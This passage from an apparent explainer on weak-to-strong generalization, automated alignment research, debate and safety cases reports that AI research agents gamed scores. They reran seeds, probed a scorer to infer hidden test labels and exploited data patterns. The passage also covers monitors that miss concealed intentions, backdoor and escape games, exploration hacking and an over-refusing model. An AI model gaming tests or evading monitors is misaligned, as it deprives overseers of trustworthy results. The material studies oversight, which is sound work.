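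PGR is negative only when the student ends up less accurate than its supervisor, so it can be positive even when training has made a student that started well above its supervisor less accurate. For example, a supervisor might be right 50% of the time, and a student 75% of the time before training, 65% after training on weak labels and 85% after training on correct ones. The student's PGR is 0.43, but the fraction is −1 if the baseline is the untrained student's accuracy instead of the supervisor's.

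*A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) reports that ordinary training on weak labels often made GPT-3.5-Turbo substantially worse at mathematics than it was before training. On a task that involved answering in a particular persona, accuracy also fell below the untrained model's, and fell further as the labels got worse. Using examples in the prompt to improve the labels before training avoided most of this loss.

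Performance gap recovered (PGR) is meaningless if the ceiling model scores below the supervisor. If the supervisor scores 80%, the ceiling model 78% and the student 76%, PGR is 2, although the student is the worst of the three. Researchers therefore have to leave out datasets with little or no gap, and the cutoff they choose affects the average PGR.

Scores also depend on how a study averages PGR across datasets. Suppose a student has PGRs of 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 on four datasets with 20-point gaps, and −3 on a fifth with a one-point gap. The median is 0.5 and the mean is −0.2. Dividing the total points gained by the total gap gives 0.46. Burns and colleagues report medians for their 22 language datasets, which prevents one tiny gap from dominating the result. But a median also hides failures, such as the datasets on which their confidence loss helped little or did harm.

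### What theory says about the gain

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions a student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. Their theorem covers tasks with a numerical answer, such as predicting how well a molecule dissolves. Error is the average squared distance from the truth, and the "misfit" is the average squared distance between the student's predictions and the supervisor's. The theorem says:

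student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

If the supervisor's error is 10 and the misfit is 4, the student's error is at most 6. With correct labels and enough data, a student that meets the theorem's conditions would make no errors. A PGR calculated from errors would therefore be at least 4/10, or 0.4.

The proof is geometric. The student can represent only some functions, and training finds the one closest to the supervisor's labels. Suppose the student can represent the true function, and the set of functions it can represent is convex, meaning that any blend of two functions in the set is also in the set. Then the line from the student's function to the supervisor's and the line from the student's function to the true one meet at a right angle or wider. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from the supervisor's function to the true one is at least the sum of the other two squared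 distances.

In experiments with artificial data and with molecules, the gain was very close to the misfit, which an experimenter can measure without knowing any correct answers. But when Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models, so that the better one supervised the worse, the misfit matched the student's loss of accuracy instead. They saw the same reversal without a swap when they cut the pretraining data sharply, because the larger network then learned worse representations than the smaller one. Misfit therefore predicts improvement only if the experimenter already has reason to think that the student understands the task better than its supervisor.

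The conditions also exclude much of what researchers test. Training only the last layer of a network satisfies the convexity condition, but training the whole network generally does not. A second version of the theorem adds some error to allow for limited data and for a student that can only approximate the truth. Neither version covers classification, which includes the yes-or-no questions in the original OpenAI study.

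*Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does cover classification, but its result is weaker. The student's error can differ from the supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement, so a student that hardly disagrees with its supervisor can't be much better or much worse. Ordinary training is designed to reduce this disagreement, so it also limits how much the student can improve on the supervisor.

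Xue and colleagues compare the student with the ceiling model rather than with the supervisor. Under suitable conditions, the student's error is roughly the ceiling model's error plus the average squared distance between their predictions. The student falls short of the ceiling when the supervisor makes mistakes about things that the student's main representations cover but the supervisor's miss. Measuring this overlap requires no correct labels for the task, and the measurement predicted which pairs of models would do well in tests with 52 language models. Their proofs treat fine-tuning as fitting a linear function on fixed representations, but the predictions also held when they trained whole models.

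Dong and colleagues ask why a student would outperform a supervisor that can already do the task. In their account, the supervisor's errors come mainly from noise in the labels it learned from. The student copies this noise where the two models rely on the same features of the data, and averages it out where they rely on different ones. For example, if a supervisor recognises makes of car by their shape and a student by their logos, the supervisor's mistakes about shapes will be random with respect to the logos.

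One of their simulations has a supervisor that uses 200 features and a student that uses 100. If the overlap between them is 10 features and the student trains on 1,000 weak labels, their formula implies a PGR of at least about 0.85. With an overlap of 90 features, the lower bound is only about 0.5. These figures assume that both models could represent the task almost perfectly.

In this theory, more weak labels help the student. Burns and colleagues expected the opposite, reasoning that with unlimited data a student would learn to imitate its supervisor perfectly and PGR would fall to zero. The two views differ because Burns and colleagues assume that the student can represent all of the supervisor's mistakes, which a student with different features cannot do. On either view, PGR depends on the amount of training data as well as on the models, so two studies of the same pair of models could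 report different scores.

### Whether a few correct labels would do better

A high PGR does not show that weak supervision was worth using. Most supervisors in these experiments learned from correct labels, and the experimenter could have given those labels directly to the strong model. Dong and colleagues compare the two options with the outperforming ratio:

outperforming ratio = error of the strong model trained on the supervisor's correct labels / error of the student trained on weak labels

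An outperforming ratio above 1 favours weak supervision, while a ratio below 1 means that training the strong model directly gives better results with less computation. Suppose the supervisor's error is 20, the student's is 10 and the ceiling model's is 5. PGR is 0.67, which looks like a success. But if the strong model has an error of 8 when trained directly on the labels used to train the supervisor, the outperforming ratio is 8/10, or 0.8, so using the weak labels took more computation and gave a worse result.

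In the simulations, the student beat both its supervisor and the directly trained model when the overlap between features was small and correct labels were fairly scarce. With enough correct labels, the directly trained model beat the student. When the overlap was large, the student beat its supervisor but not the directly trained model. When the labels had little noise, the student sometimes did not beat its supervisor either.

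Burns and colleagues did not report this ratio, but their design suggests that direct training would probably have outperformed weak supervision wherever PGR was well below 1. The supervisor and the ceiling model each learned from correct labels for half of the examples, so training the strong model directly on the supervisor's half should bring it close to the ceiling.

Direct training is impossible where no correct labels exist, but people may be able to provide some for easier cases. Burns and colleagues trained models on chess using only correct solutions to easy puzzles. The models improved on the test as a whole, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than without training. A few correct labels may therefore be a poor substitute for weak supervision if people can provide them only for cases that are already easy to oversee.

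The theory behind the outperforming ratio does not settle whether scores from different studies can be compared, because it assumes that the labelled examples are a random sample of the task and that the supervisor's errors are mostly noise. Overseers who consistently miss one kind of flaw, like those using Method A, violate the second assumption, and collecting more of their verdicts would not average out the error.

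## What happened when automated researchers optimised the score

Researchers usually report PGR at the end of an experiment. In April 2026, Anthropic made it a target and had nine AI agents try to raise it. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes how the agents proposed their own training methods, wrote the code, ran the experiments and decided what to try next.

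### From 0.23 to 0.97

The agents worked on chat preference, the task of predicting which of two chatbot answers people preferred. PGR on this kind of task was usually only about 0.1 in the original OpenAI study. Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, a model with half a billion parameters, supervised Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 4 billion. Models this small train quickly, so each run took less than two hours.

To set a baseline, two human researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, including ordinary training on the supervisor's labels and training only on the labels the supervisor was confident about. Their best PGR was 0.23.

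The agents were copies of Claude Opus 4.6 and started with the code for these methods. Each had its own workspace, which did not contain the correct labels, and they shared results on a forum. To score a method, an agent sent its predictions to a separate server, which returned the PGR. After five more days and a combined 800 hours of work, the agents had reached a PGR of 0.97. The search cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

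Each agent also received a vague suggestion about where to begin, such as reweighting the training data or examining the strong model's internal workings. Without these suggestions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas. They made much less progress, according to Anthropic, though they still reached almost three times the human score. Imposing a fixed sequence of research steps made results worse, because it led agents to run full experiments on ideas that a quick test could have ruled out.

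The comparison with people is rough. Two people working eight-hour days for a week would put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The people were also tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The forum post *Takes on Automating Alignment* suggests that people could have beaten the agents if they had run as many experiments. That may be true, but the ability to run so many experiments is much of the appeal of using agents.

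### How one of the methods worked

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail, and the best of these had a PGR of 0.93. It relies on the idea that a model that knows which of two answers is better should give the same verdict whichever answer comes first. The method has five steps:

1. Search the strong model's internal activity for a pattern that reverses when the two answers change places. The search needs no labels, but it does not reveal which way round the pattern should be read. The method chooses the reading that agrees with the supervisor on most examples.
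2. Compare this pattern's verdict with the supervisor's label on every example. Give a high weight to examples where they agree with confidence and a very low weight to those where they disagree.
3. Train the strong model briefly on a sample that favours the high-weight examples, with each pair of answers in both orders.
4. Make small random changes to the trained model, and adjust it in the directions that make its verdicts more confident and more consistent between the two orders. This step uses no labels either.
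5. Repeat the process from 16 random starting points and average the predictions, leaving out the most extreme.

The supervisor's labels matter in the first three steps, but the method also depends heavily on the strong model's consistency. This fits the view that weak labels mainly draw out what a strong model already knows. The method could also fail in a way the score would not show on a task without correct labels. A model that consistently preferred flattering answers would pass the consistency check, and the fourth step would probably strengthen that preference.

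Some of the other methods were much simpler. One trained the student first on the half of the examples the supervisor was most confident about, then on all the examples with smaller adjustments. Its PGR was 0.68, almost three times the best human result.

### Higher scores without better supervision

The agents also found ways to raise PGR that had nothing to do with supervision. On a task that involved judging whether mathematics solutions were correct, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. It ignored the supervisor and told the strong model to choose that answer. On a similar task with computer programs, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. They also grouped programs by which model had probably written them, since some models made fewer mistakes than others.

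Other tricks exploited the scoring. Agents trained the same method with many random seeds, the numbers that set the chance elements of training, and kept the run that happened to score highest. In an extreme case, an agent used the model from that run to train the next one and then repeated the selection. Agents also worked out a few of the hidden test labels by changing their predictions and watching how the score changed.

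Researchers normally use a validation set to choose between versions of a method and keep a separate test set for the final result. The test set is a fair check only if it wasn't used to make that choice. Here, agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and used the scores to decide what to pursue, so the test set served as a validation set.

Suppose an agent tries 100 versions of a method, each with a true PGR of 0.5. If chance gives the measured scores a standard deviation of 0.1, the top-scoring version will score about 0.75 on average. On new questions, that version would score about 0.5.

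Limiting submissions solved the problem only when the limit was very strict, such as ten submissions in hundreds of hours. Under looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks. Testing on questions from unfamiliar datasets did not solve it. On mathematics and code, methods that exploited patterns in the data often did well on those questions too, because the unfamiliar datasets contained the same patterns.

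Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. None of the authors had predicted the tricks, and when they changed the setup to block some, the agents found others. Wen and colleagues therefore used chat preference, which was harder to game, for the main search and kept mathematics and code for testing the finished methods. The 0.97 still comes from the test set that guided the search, so it is probably somewhat too high.

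### New tasks and a larger model

The transfer tests applied the two best methods from the chat task to mathematics and code. The researchers could adjust settings such as the learning rate but could not add or remove parts of a method.

| Method | PGR on mathematics | PGR on code |
|---|---|---|
| Best on chat | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second best on chat | 0.75 | Made results worse |

The 0.47 on code was about twice the best result from the human-tuned methods. The second method relied heavily on the strong model's predictions before training, which were much less accurate on code than on mathematics. These results are better evidence of progress than the 0.97, because the agents developed both methods on chat data and had no reason to build in shortcuts for other tasks.

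A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, was less successful. The method raised the score on a test of chatbot helpfulness by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method, but according to the research report it had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the method that reached 0.97.

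The method used in the trial tries to correct the supervisor's labels by combining the strong model's initial preference between the two answers with an estimate of how often the supervisor is wrong in different kinds of cases. Sonnet 4's initial preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect this was partly because they asked the model for a single letter, A or B, without letting it reason first. They also concluded that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular datasets and models, and work elsewhere only if those features are present.

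### Ten failures and a similar fraction

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a different kind of problem in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Teams of five agents, now copies of Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, one at a time. Each team worked for up to 48 hours and trained with each method for about half an hour on one graphics processor.

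The study involved no weak supervisor, but its score is another gap fraction:

share of gap closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the untrained model's score on a safety benchmark, and 1 is a perfect score. PGR uses a ceiling that a real model has reached, but a perfect score on these benchmarks may be impossible for any model. A low percentage could therefore mean that the method was poor or that the ceiling was unrealistic.

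The agents optimised three to five benchmarks for each failure. Chen and colleagues combined the fractions of the gap closed on each benchmark with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the appropriate root. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. If it makes no progress on one benchmark, the combined score is zero. This makes it harder to get a high score by exploiting a single benchmark.

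They also changed the rules in response to the earlier tricks. Agents had to submit a trained model instead of a list of predictions, and never saw the benchmark questions. They could not train on text written by themselves or by a larger model, which would have let them copy Claude's behaviour. Before each run, another copy of Claude read the code and could reject it. Chen and colleagues report these results for the best method on each failure.

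| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says things it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with harmful requests in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
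| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For every failure, the researchers kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. The researchers then used these benchmarks to choose among the leading methods. Since this turned the benchmarks into validation sets, they ran a further test with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents situations that might provoke bad behaviour and another judges the response. The chosen methods did better than no training on almost every failure and conversation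 length, and also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

Using several benchmarks seems to have been important. When a team optimised only one prompt injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but 2% and −12% on two related benchmarks it had not seen. Three teams working on single jailbreak benchmarks got similar results.

Even with several benchmarks, a higher score did not always mean a much safer model. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5 out of 10 in the Petri audit, where lower is better. A method from the middle of the agents' rankings reduced this to 5.4, and the winning method reduced it to 5.7. On prompt injection, methods up to the middle of the rankings had also achieved most of the improvement. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each of these two failures, so they leave open whether the gains stop.

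The agents could also make a model look safer by making it less useful. In a week-long run on a larger model, the best accepted method had a combined score of 21.6 out of 100 across ten kinds of harm. Another method scored 48.0, but the researchers rejected it because the model refused too many harmless requests, a problem they found only because they checked for it separately.

The checks on general ability were fairly loose. The full report shows that scores for following instructions fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, although Anthropic says the fixes did not degrade capabilities. Because the check used only 200 test questions, it usually would not reject a method unless the score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points.

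As in April, the agents did well against people. Twenty-eight safety researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. The researchers earned $150 an hour, while an agent's model use cost about $4 an hour. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and reported the best. Anthropic reports that agents closed 85% of the deception gap and people closed 20%, but the human figure is an average over all proposals. The best agent method was only 20% better than the best human one.

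A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 research records, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent had rerun the same method hoping for a luckier score, as some agents had in April. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues report for the ten failures came from a detected cheating attempt. The monitor relied partly on agents stating their intentions in their written reasoning, so it might miss an agent that left them out.

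The last experiment came closer to production training than the Sonnet 4 trial. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Its best dataset, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is impressive for so little data, but Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that same audit score, which probably raised its result.

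### Whether better evaluations are enough

Wen and colleagues conclude that agents can already do research on problems with a measurable outcome. They expect the main bottleneck to become designing evaluations that agents can optimise without overfitting (learning tricks that work only on a particular test). Jan Leike, a co-author, argues in *Alignment is not solved* that many parts of alignment research are already measurable, including scalable oversight through PGR. Leike suggests having models with poor research judgement try many ideas and replicate the most interesting results.

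In May 2026, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute gave reasons to doubt this plan in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They assume the agents are not trying to sabotage the work, and worry that even honest agents could produce convincing but mistaken evidence that a dangerous model is safe.

Nobody can directly measure how a much more capable model would behave given the chance to do serious harm. Researchers must judge this from substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. Training agents on human approval of such judgements would remove the mistakes that reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss. People currently choose the metrics, including PGR, but agents may later propose their own. A flawed metric would then affect all the research that optimised it.

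Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose ten papers each suggest that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rest on the same assumption, which has a 20% chance of being false, they could all be wrong one time in five. Agents that share the same training are likely to share assumptions, and people reading their papers may not notice.

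Other sciences have corrected many such errors through further experiments. Joe Carlsmith was fairly hopeful about this in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), because he thought much alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. But an AI developer cannot safely release a dangerous superintelligence to check its tests. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the institute's alignment team, compares the problem to testing a drug. Giving the drug to a patient provides direct evidence but may kill the patient, while a laboratory test is safe but may not predict what happens in the body. Research on making models more productive is easier to test, because a company can try a new model and see whether it earns more money.

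The two sides agree that evaluation is the hard part but disagree about how far better metrics can replace human judgement. The April experiment gives the critics some support, because the agents found flaws in the scoring that none of its designers had foreseen. It also gives the optimists some support, because the researchers caught these flaws and found methods that worked on new tasks. However, the researchers had correct labels for those tasks, which they would not have for the problems that matter most.

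Anthropic hopes to get round this by finding weak-to-strong methods that work across many subjects, then using them to train agents to evaluate work that has no clear score. A high PGR on mathematics and code would not be enough to show that the methods still work there. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, researchers would need either a reliable theory of how training generalises or a better way to evaluate the final task.

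Chen and colleagues reply to the argument by saying that their own work is comparatively safe to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". But people chose those benchmarks, and AI models grade the answers on some of them. In a retitled version of the report, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) say instead that benchmarks or evaluations specified in advance decide whether a fix works. In both versions, they concede that the results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. Their reply therefore defends automation where good tests exist but does not answer the argument about harder problems.

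Leike also answers that people will be able to understand the work of an automated researcher that is only as good as they are. This seems right for now, since Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them. A reader of Leike's essay replied that every part of research requires judgement, from structuring the code to deciding which results are interesting enough to report. If copies of one model make all these choices, nobody can check them all, and there may be no independent group to notice a shared mistake.

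Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, puts the bottleneck earlier, when someone turns a vague worry into a precise question. AI can suggest ways to do this, but Africa thinks that for at least the next 18 months people will still have to judge whether the question captures the original worry. In the April experiment, people made that judgement before the agents began, by choosing weak-to-strong supervision as the problem and PGR as the score.

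## Alternative measures and the idea of success behind each

Some researchers think that accuracy and the fraction of the performance gap recovered measure the wrong thing. Their alternatives include measuring whether a method rewards the model for honesty, or how well the method works against a deceptive model.

### Rewarding truth over deception

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, criticise judge accuracy as a measure using an imaginary procedure called OpenTrust, in which the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. In their tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer to school mathematics problems more than 90% of the time, so a judge following OpenTrust would look very accurate. But the judge would not be supervising anything, and a model that started lying would succeed every time.

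They also object to consultancy as a baseline, since the judge hears only the wrong side half the time.

Their alternative is the agent score difference (ASD), which compares what a model would earn by arguing for the truth with what it would earn by arguing for a falsehood:

ASD = log(p_true) − log(p_false)

Here p_true is the probability that the judge gives the correct answer after the model argues for it, and p_false is the probability that the judge gives the wrong answer after the model argues for that one. The two need not add to 1, because they come from separate conversations. If the judge believes an honest model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the ASD is zero and the model gains nothing by being honest.

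Success in this sense means that the procedure rewards a model more for telling the truth than for lying. Training pushes a model towards whatever behaviour gets more reward, so a procedure that rewards truth and lies equally is dangerous even if today's models happen to be honest.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. GPT-4o mini judged arguments from more capable models, some of which also had a calculator. The results use a version of ASD that equals 2 × (p_true − p_false), so the highest possible score is 2.

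| Procedure | ASD |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| Judge reads one argument | 1.23 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Debate did slightly better than the alternatives. Based on the scores, the judge gave the correct answer an average probability of about 81% alone and about 85% after debates in which both sides wrote at the same time. Neither the number of turns nor the order of speaking made a significant difference.

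Consultancy did far worse than a single argument, although the main difference was that consultancy let the judge ask questions. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suspect that talking to the model makes a judge easier to manipulate. The consultants also received differently worded instructions, so the questions may not fully explain the result.

A judge who ignores the model can have a high ASD, as the first row of the table shows, so ASD does not measure how much the judge learns. A second score therefore averages the judge's performance when the model argues for the true answer and when it argues for a false one, weighted by how often the model would choose each. The weights rest on the assumption that the model argues for the truth with probability e^ASD / (1 + e^ASD), which is 80% for an ASD of 1.4 and 57% for an ASD of 0.3.

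Both scores rely on models that lie because the experimenter told them to, and a model that had learned to lie for its own purposes might lie differently. The scores are also averages, but a single piece of vulnerable code could be enough for an AI to escape, so Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that later work also look at a procedure's worst ASD.

### Oversight as a game

Regulators set numerical limits on the risk from aircraft and nuclear reactors. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, wanted a similar number for oversight, namely the probability that it succeeds for a given gap in ability. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which is the overseer, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. Models play both roles against one another and get a separate Elo rating for each, as chess players do:

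chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

With equal ratings, the Guard wins half the time. If the Houdini's rating is 400 points higher, the Guard wins about 9% of the time.

To see how these ratings depend on general ability, Engels and colleagues measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They expect that as general ability increases, a model's rating in a game will stay flat until the model can play at all, then rise in a straight line, and level off once it plays perfectly.

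They used four games. In debate, the judge is the Guard. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a killer among them. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides harmful behaviour in a program, which the Guard inspects. In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates.

Engels and colleagues also considered oversight in several steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to work, so two steps with an 80% chance each would succeed 64% of the time. For a gap of 400 points in general ability between the first overseer and the final system, they estimated the chance of success with the best number of steps:

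| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games partly because a judge who guessed would win half the debates, whereas a random player would almost never win the others. With guessing as the floor and 100% as the ceiling, debate's gap fraction is only 0.03, which is more informative here than the measure meant to improve on it.

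The slopes are more encouraging for debate than for Backdoor Code. On questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges had higher ratings, while debaters' ratings stayed about the same. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis improved faster than Guards as models became more capable. However, stronger models were better only at writing backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the Guard, so the Houdini rating partly measures programming skill.

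By this standard, a method succeeds if it keeps working as the gap grows. Applying this standard to systems more capable than any yet tested means assuming that the fitted lines continue and that one rating is enough to describe a model's general ability.

### Rewarding a model for exploiting its overseer

An oversight method may look good in an experiment only because the model never tried to take advantage of the overseer's weaknesses. A more demanding test rewards the model for doing so:

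reward = overseer's score + α × (overseer's score − reference score)

The reference score comes from an overseer without the flaws, and α sets how much the gap between the two overseers' scores adds to the model's reward. Suppose one answer gets 3 points from both overseers, while another gets 3 from the flawed overseer and 1 from the reference overseer. With α at zero, both answers earn a reward of 3. With α at 0.5, the first earns 3 and the second earns 4, so training favours the answer that fools the flawed overseer. The experimenter then measures how far performance falls according to the reference overseer.

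Researchers tried this with a simplified version of the party game Codenames. A language model gave a one-word clue, and a fixed program guessed words in order of their similarity to the clue until it guessed a forbidden one. The true score was the number of good words it guessed before that. The flawed overseers were programs that failed to check some of the four forbidden words.

When an overseer scored the clues directly and ignored one forbidden word, setting α to 0.375 lowered the true score by about 0.65. The overseer's own score fell by only 0.05, so anyone relying on that score would have had almost no warning.

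In this experiment's version of consultancy, the model also listed the words its clue was meant to suggest, and the overseer only had to judge whether the program would guess them all. This setup was harder to exploit. Even with α at 0.75 and an overseer that ignored two forbidden words, the true score fell by about 0.3.

A method passes this kind of test if it still produces good work from a model that gets more reward by cheating. But the experimenter has to know which flaws to simulate. None of the methods in the Codenames experiment could correct an overseer whose final judgements were biased, and listing people's biases is much harder than listing forbidden words.

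A model may also learn to exploit its judge without any special reward. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tracks this with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well a judge's verdicts match the truth. The MCC is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one who guesses.

Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge who approves everything is 75% accurate but has an MCC of 0. A judge who approves 60 of the correct solutions and rejects 15 of the 25 wrong ones is also 75% accurate but has an MCC of 0.38. Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 over accuracy for a similar reason. Macro-F1 would be 0.43 for the first judge and 0.69 for the second.

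When the model was trained without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily while the model's reward rose. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, but only if the critic was limited to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic learned to win almost every debate by writing at length.

The same study reports a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 45%. The model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% when it trained on correct answers, so the 45% corresponds to a gain of about two percentage points. The researchers consider the stability more important, but a PGR that compares peak accuracies does not measure it. A developer without correct answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, and may keep training while the model gets worse.

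### Leaving some debates unresolved

In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman describes a goal that average accuracy does not measure. He wants the answers a judge accepts to be reliable, even if many debates end without an accepted answer. A judge should stay at 50% confidence until a debater has made a complete case, even if that debater argued much better than the other. One of his examples is asking a model to propose drug molecules for a new disease, where a tentative answer would be of little use.

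This requires measuring both the share of questions the judge settles and the share of those the judge gets right. Suppose researchers test a cautious method and a decisive method on 100 questions each, and the judge guesses whenever a debate is unresolved.

| | Cautious method | Decisive method |
|---|---|---|
| Questions settled | 60 | 100 |
| Settled correctly | 59 | 85 |
| Accuracy on settled questions | 98% | 85% |
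| Accuracy on all questions, with guesses | 79% | 85% |

The decisive method's average accuracy is six points higher than the cautious method's. But anyone who acted on the settled answers would be wrong 15 times with the decisive method and once with the cautious one.

Bowman reports that judges of human debates in the study by Michael and colleagues were right about 84% of the time and confidently wrong on 6% or 7% of questions. The judges were therefore unsure about more than half of the verdicts they got wrong. Bowman still found the confident mistakes worrying, because the participants had practised for several hours a week over several months. The groups in the 2022 sandwiching study were confidently wrong more often, though the two studies may have used different thresholds for confidence.

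Selective accuracy is useful only if confidence is a good guide to being right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found some evidence that it is, since people's verdicts after a debate were more reliable when given with high confidence.

A study also has to report the share of questions that judges settle, because a judge could avoid all mistakes by never settling anything. A dishonest debater who cannot win might also try to prevent a verdict by confusing matters. Bowman points out that some correct answers may have no supporting argument that a person could follow, and that people may have blind spots that no amount of training removes. The first problem would leave useful questions unanswered, but the second is worse because judges would confidently settle questions wrongly.

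### What a safety case needs

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper, after which the company resets the data centre. The main danger they consider is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

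The developer trains the agent through debate so that honesty is its best strategy. The sketch needs judges who can tell which side is right, but it also requires the following:

- The debaters must have learned to play nearly as well as they can. A model might avoid trying a strong counterargument so that training never reinforces it, a problem known as exploration hacking. Nobody yet knows how to rule this out reliably.
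- Obfuscated arguments must not be a winning strategy. These contain a flaw that neither debater can find with a realistic amount of computation.
- Small changes in the probabilities given to individual claims must not change the final answer.
- Human judgements must have little systematic error, and any model that imitates the human judges must do so faithfully. Random errors should average out during training.
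- The agent must stay honest in use. In the sketch, the developer keeps training it on debates about its actual work.
- The setting must be one where a few mistakes cannot cause a disaster.

The last requirement makes the acceptable error rate depend on what the agent is doing. Suppose sabotage takes at least five harmful actions and the agent takes 1,000 actions before the reset. It would make one mistake on average with an error rate of 0.1%, and ten with a rate of 1%. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst case, in which every mistake is harmful, so 99% accuracy would not be enough here.

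This error rate describes the agent after training, whereas most debate experiments measure the judge. Elasky and colleagues therefore say their experiments test only whether debate gives a weak judge a more accurate signal, a narrower prerequisite of the safety case.

Success here means a complete argument about one system in one setting, which no single score can provide. Buhl and colleagues think the argument is not strong with current techniques, and it does not cover settings where one error could be catastrophic. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more generally for mostly trying to justify a system after it has been built. Industries with long experience of safety cases use them throughout a system's life to reduce its hazards.

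### Human effort and changed beliefs

Oversight also takes people's time, which accuracy does not measure. Bowman reports that the debates in the human study were 68% as long as the consultancies, because a judge with a single adviser had to ask about everything an opponent would have raised.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines a theoretical measure of this effort called debate query complexity, which is the smallest number of bits (yes-or-no pieces of information) a judge must read to be sure of reaching the right verdict.

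Cross-examination is one way to keep the number of bits the judge reads low. The first debater writes out every step of a long computation, and the second points to one step that is wrong. The judge reads that step's number, then checks its two inputs and its output. For a computation with s steps, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. A computation with about a million steps needs 23 bits, and doubling its length adds one more.

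Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a similar logarithmic number of bits is enough for every problem that debate can decide efficiently. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) likewise looks for debates that settle a question while consulting human judgement as few times as possible. These results show how little checking could be enough in principle. They assume that the honest side always finds the error and that the judge never makes a mistake when checking it, and these are the assumptions most likely to fail in an experiment.

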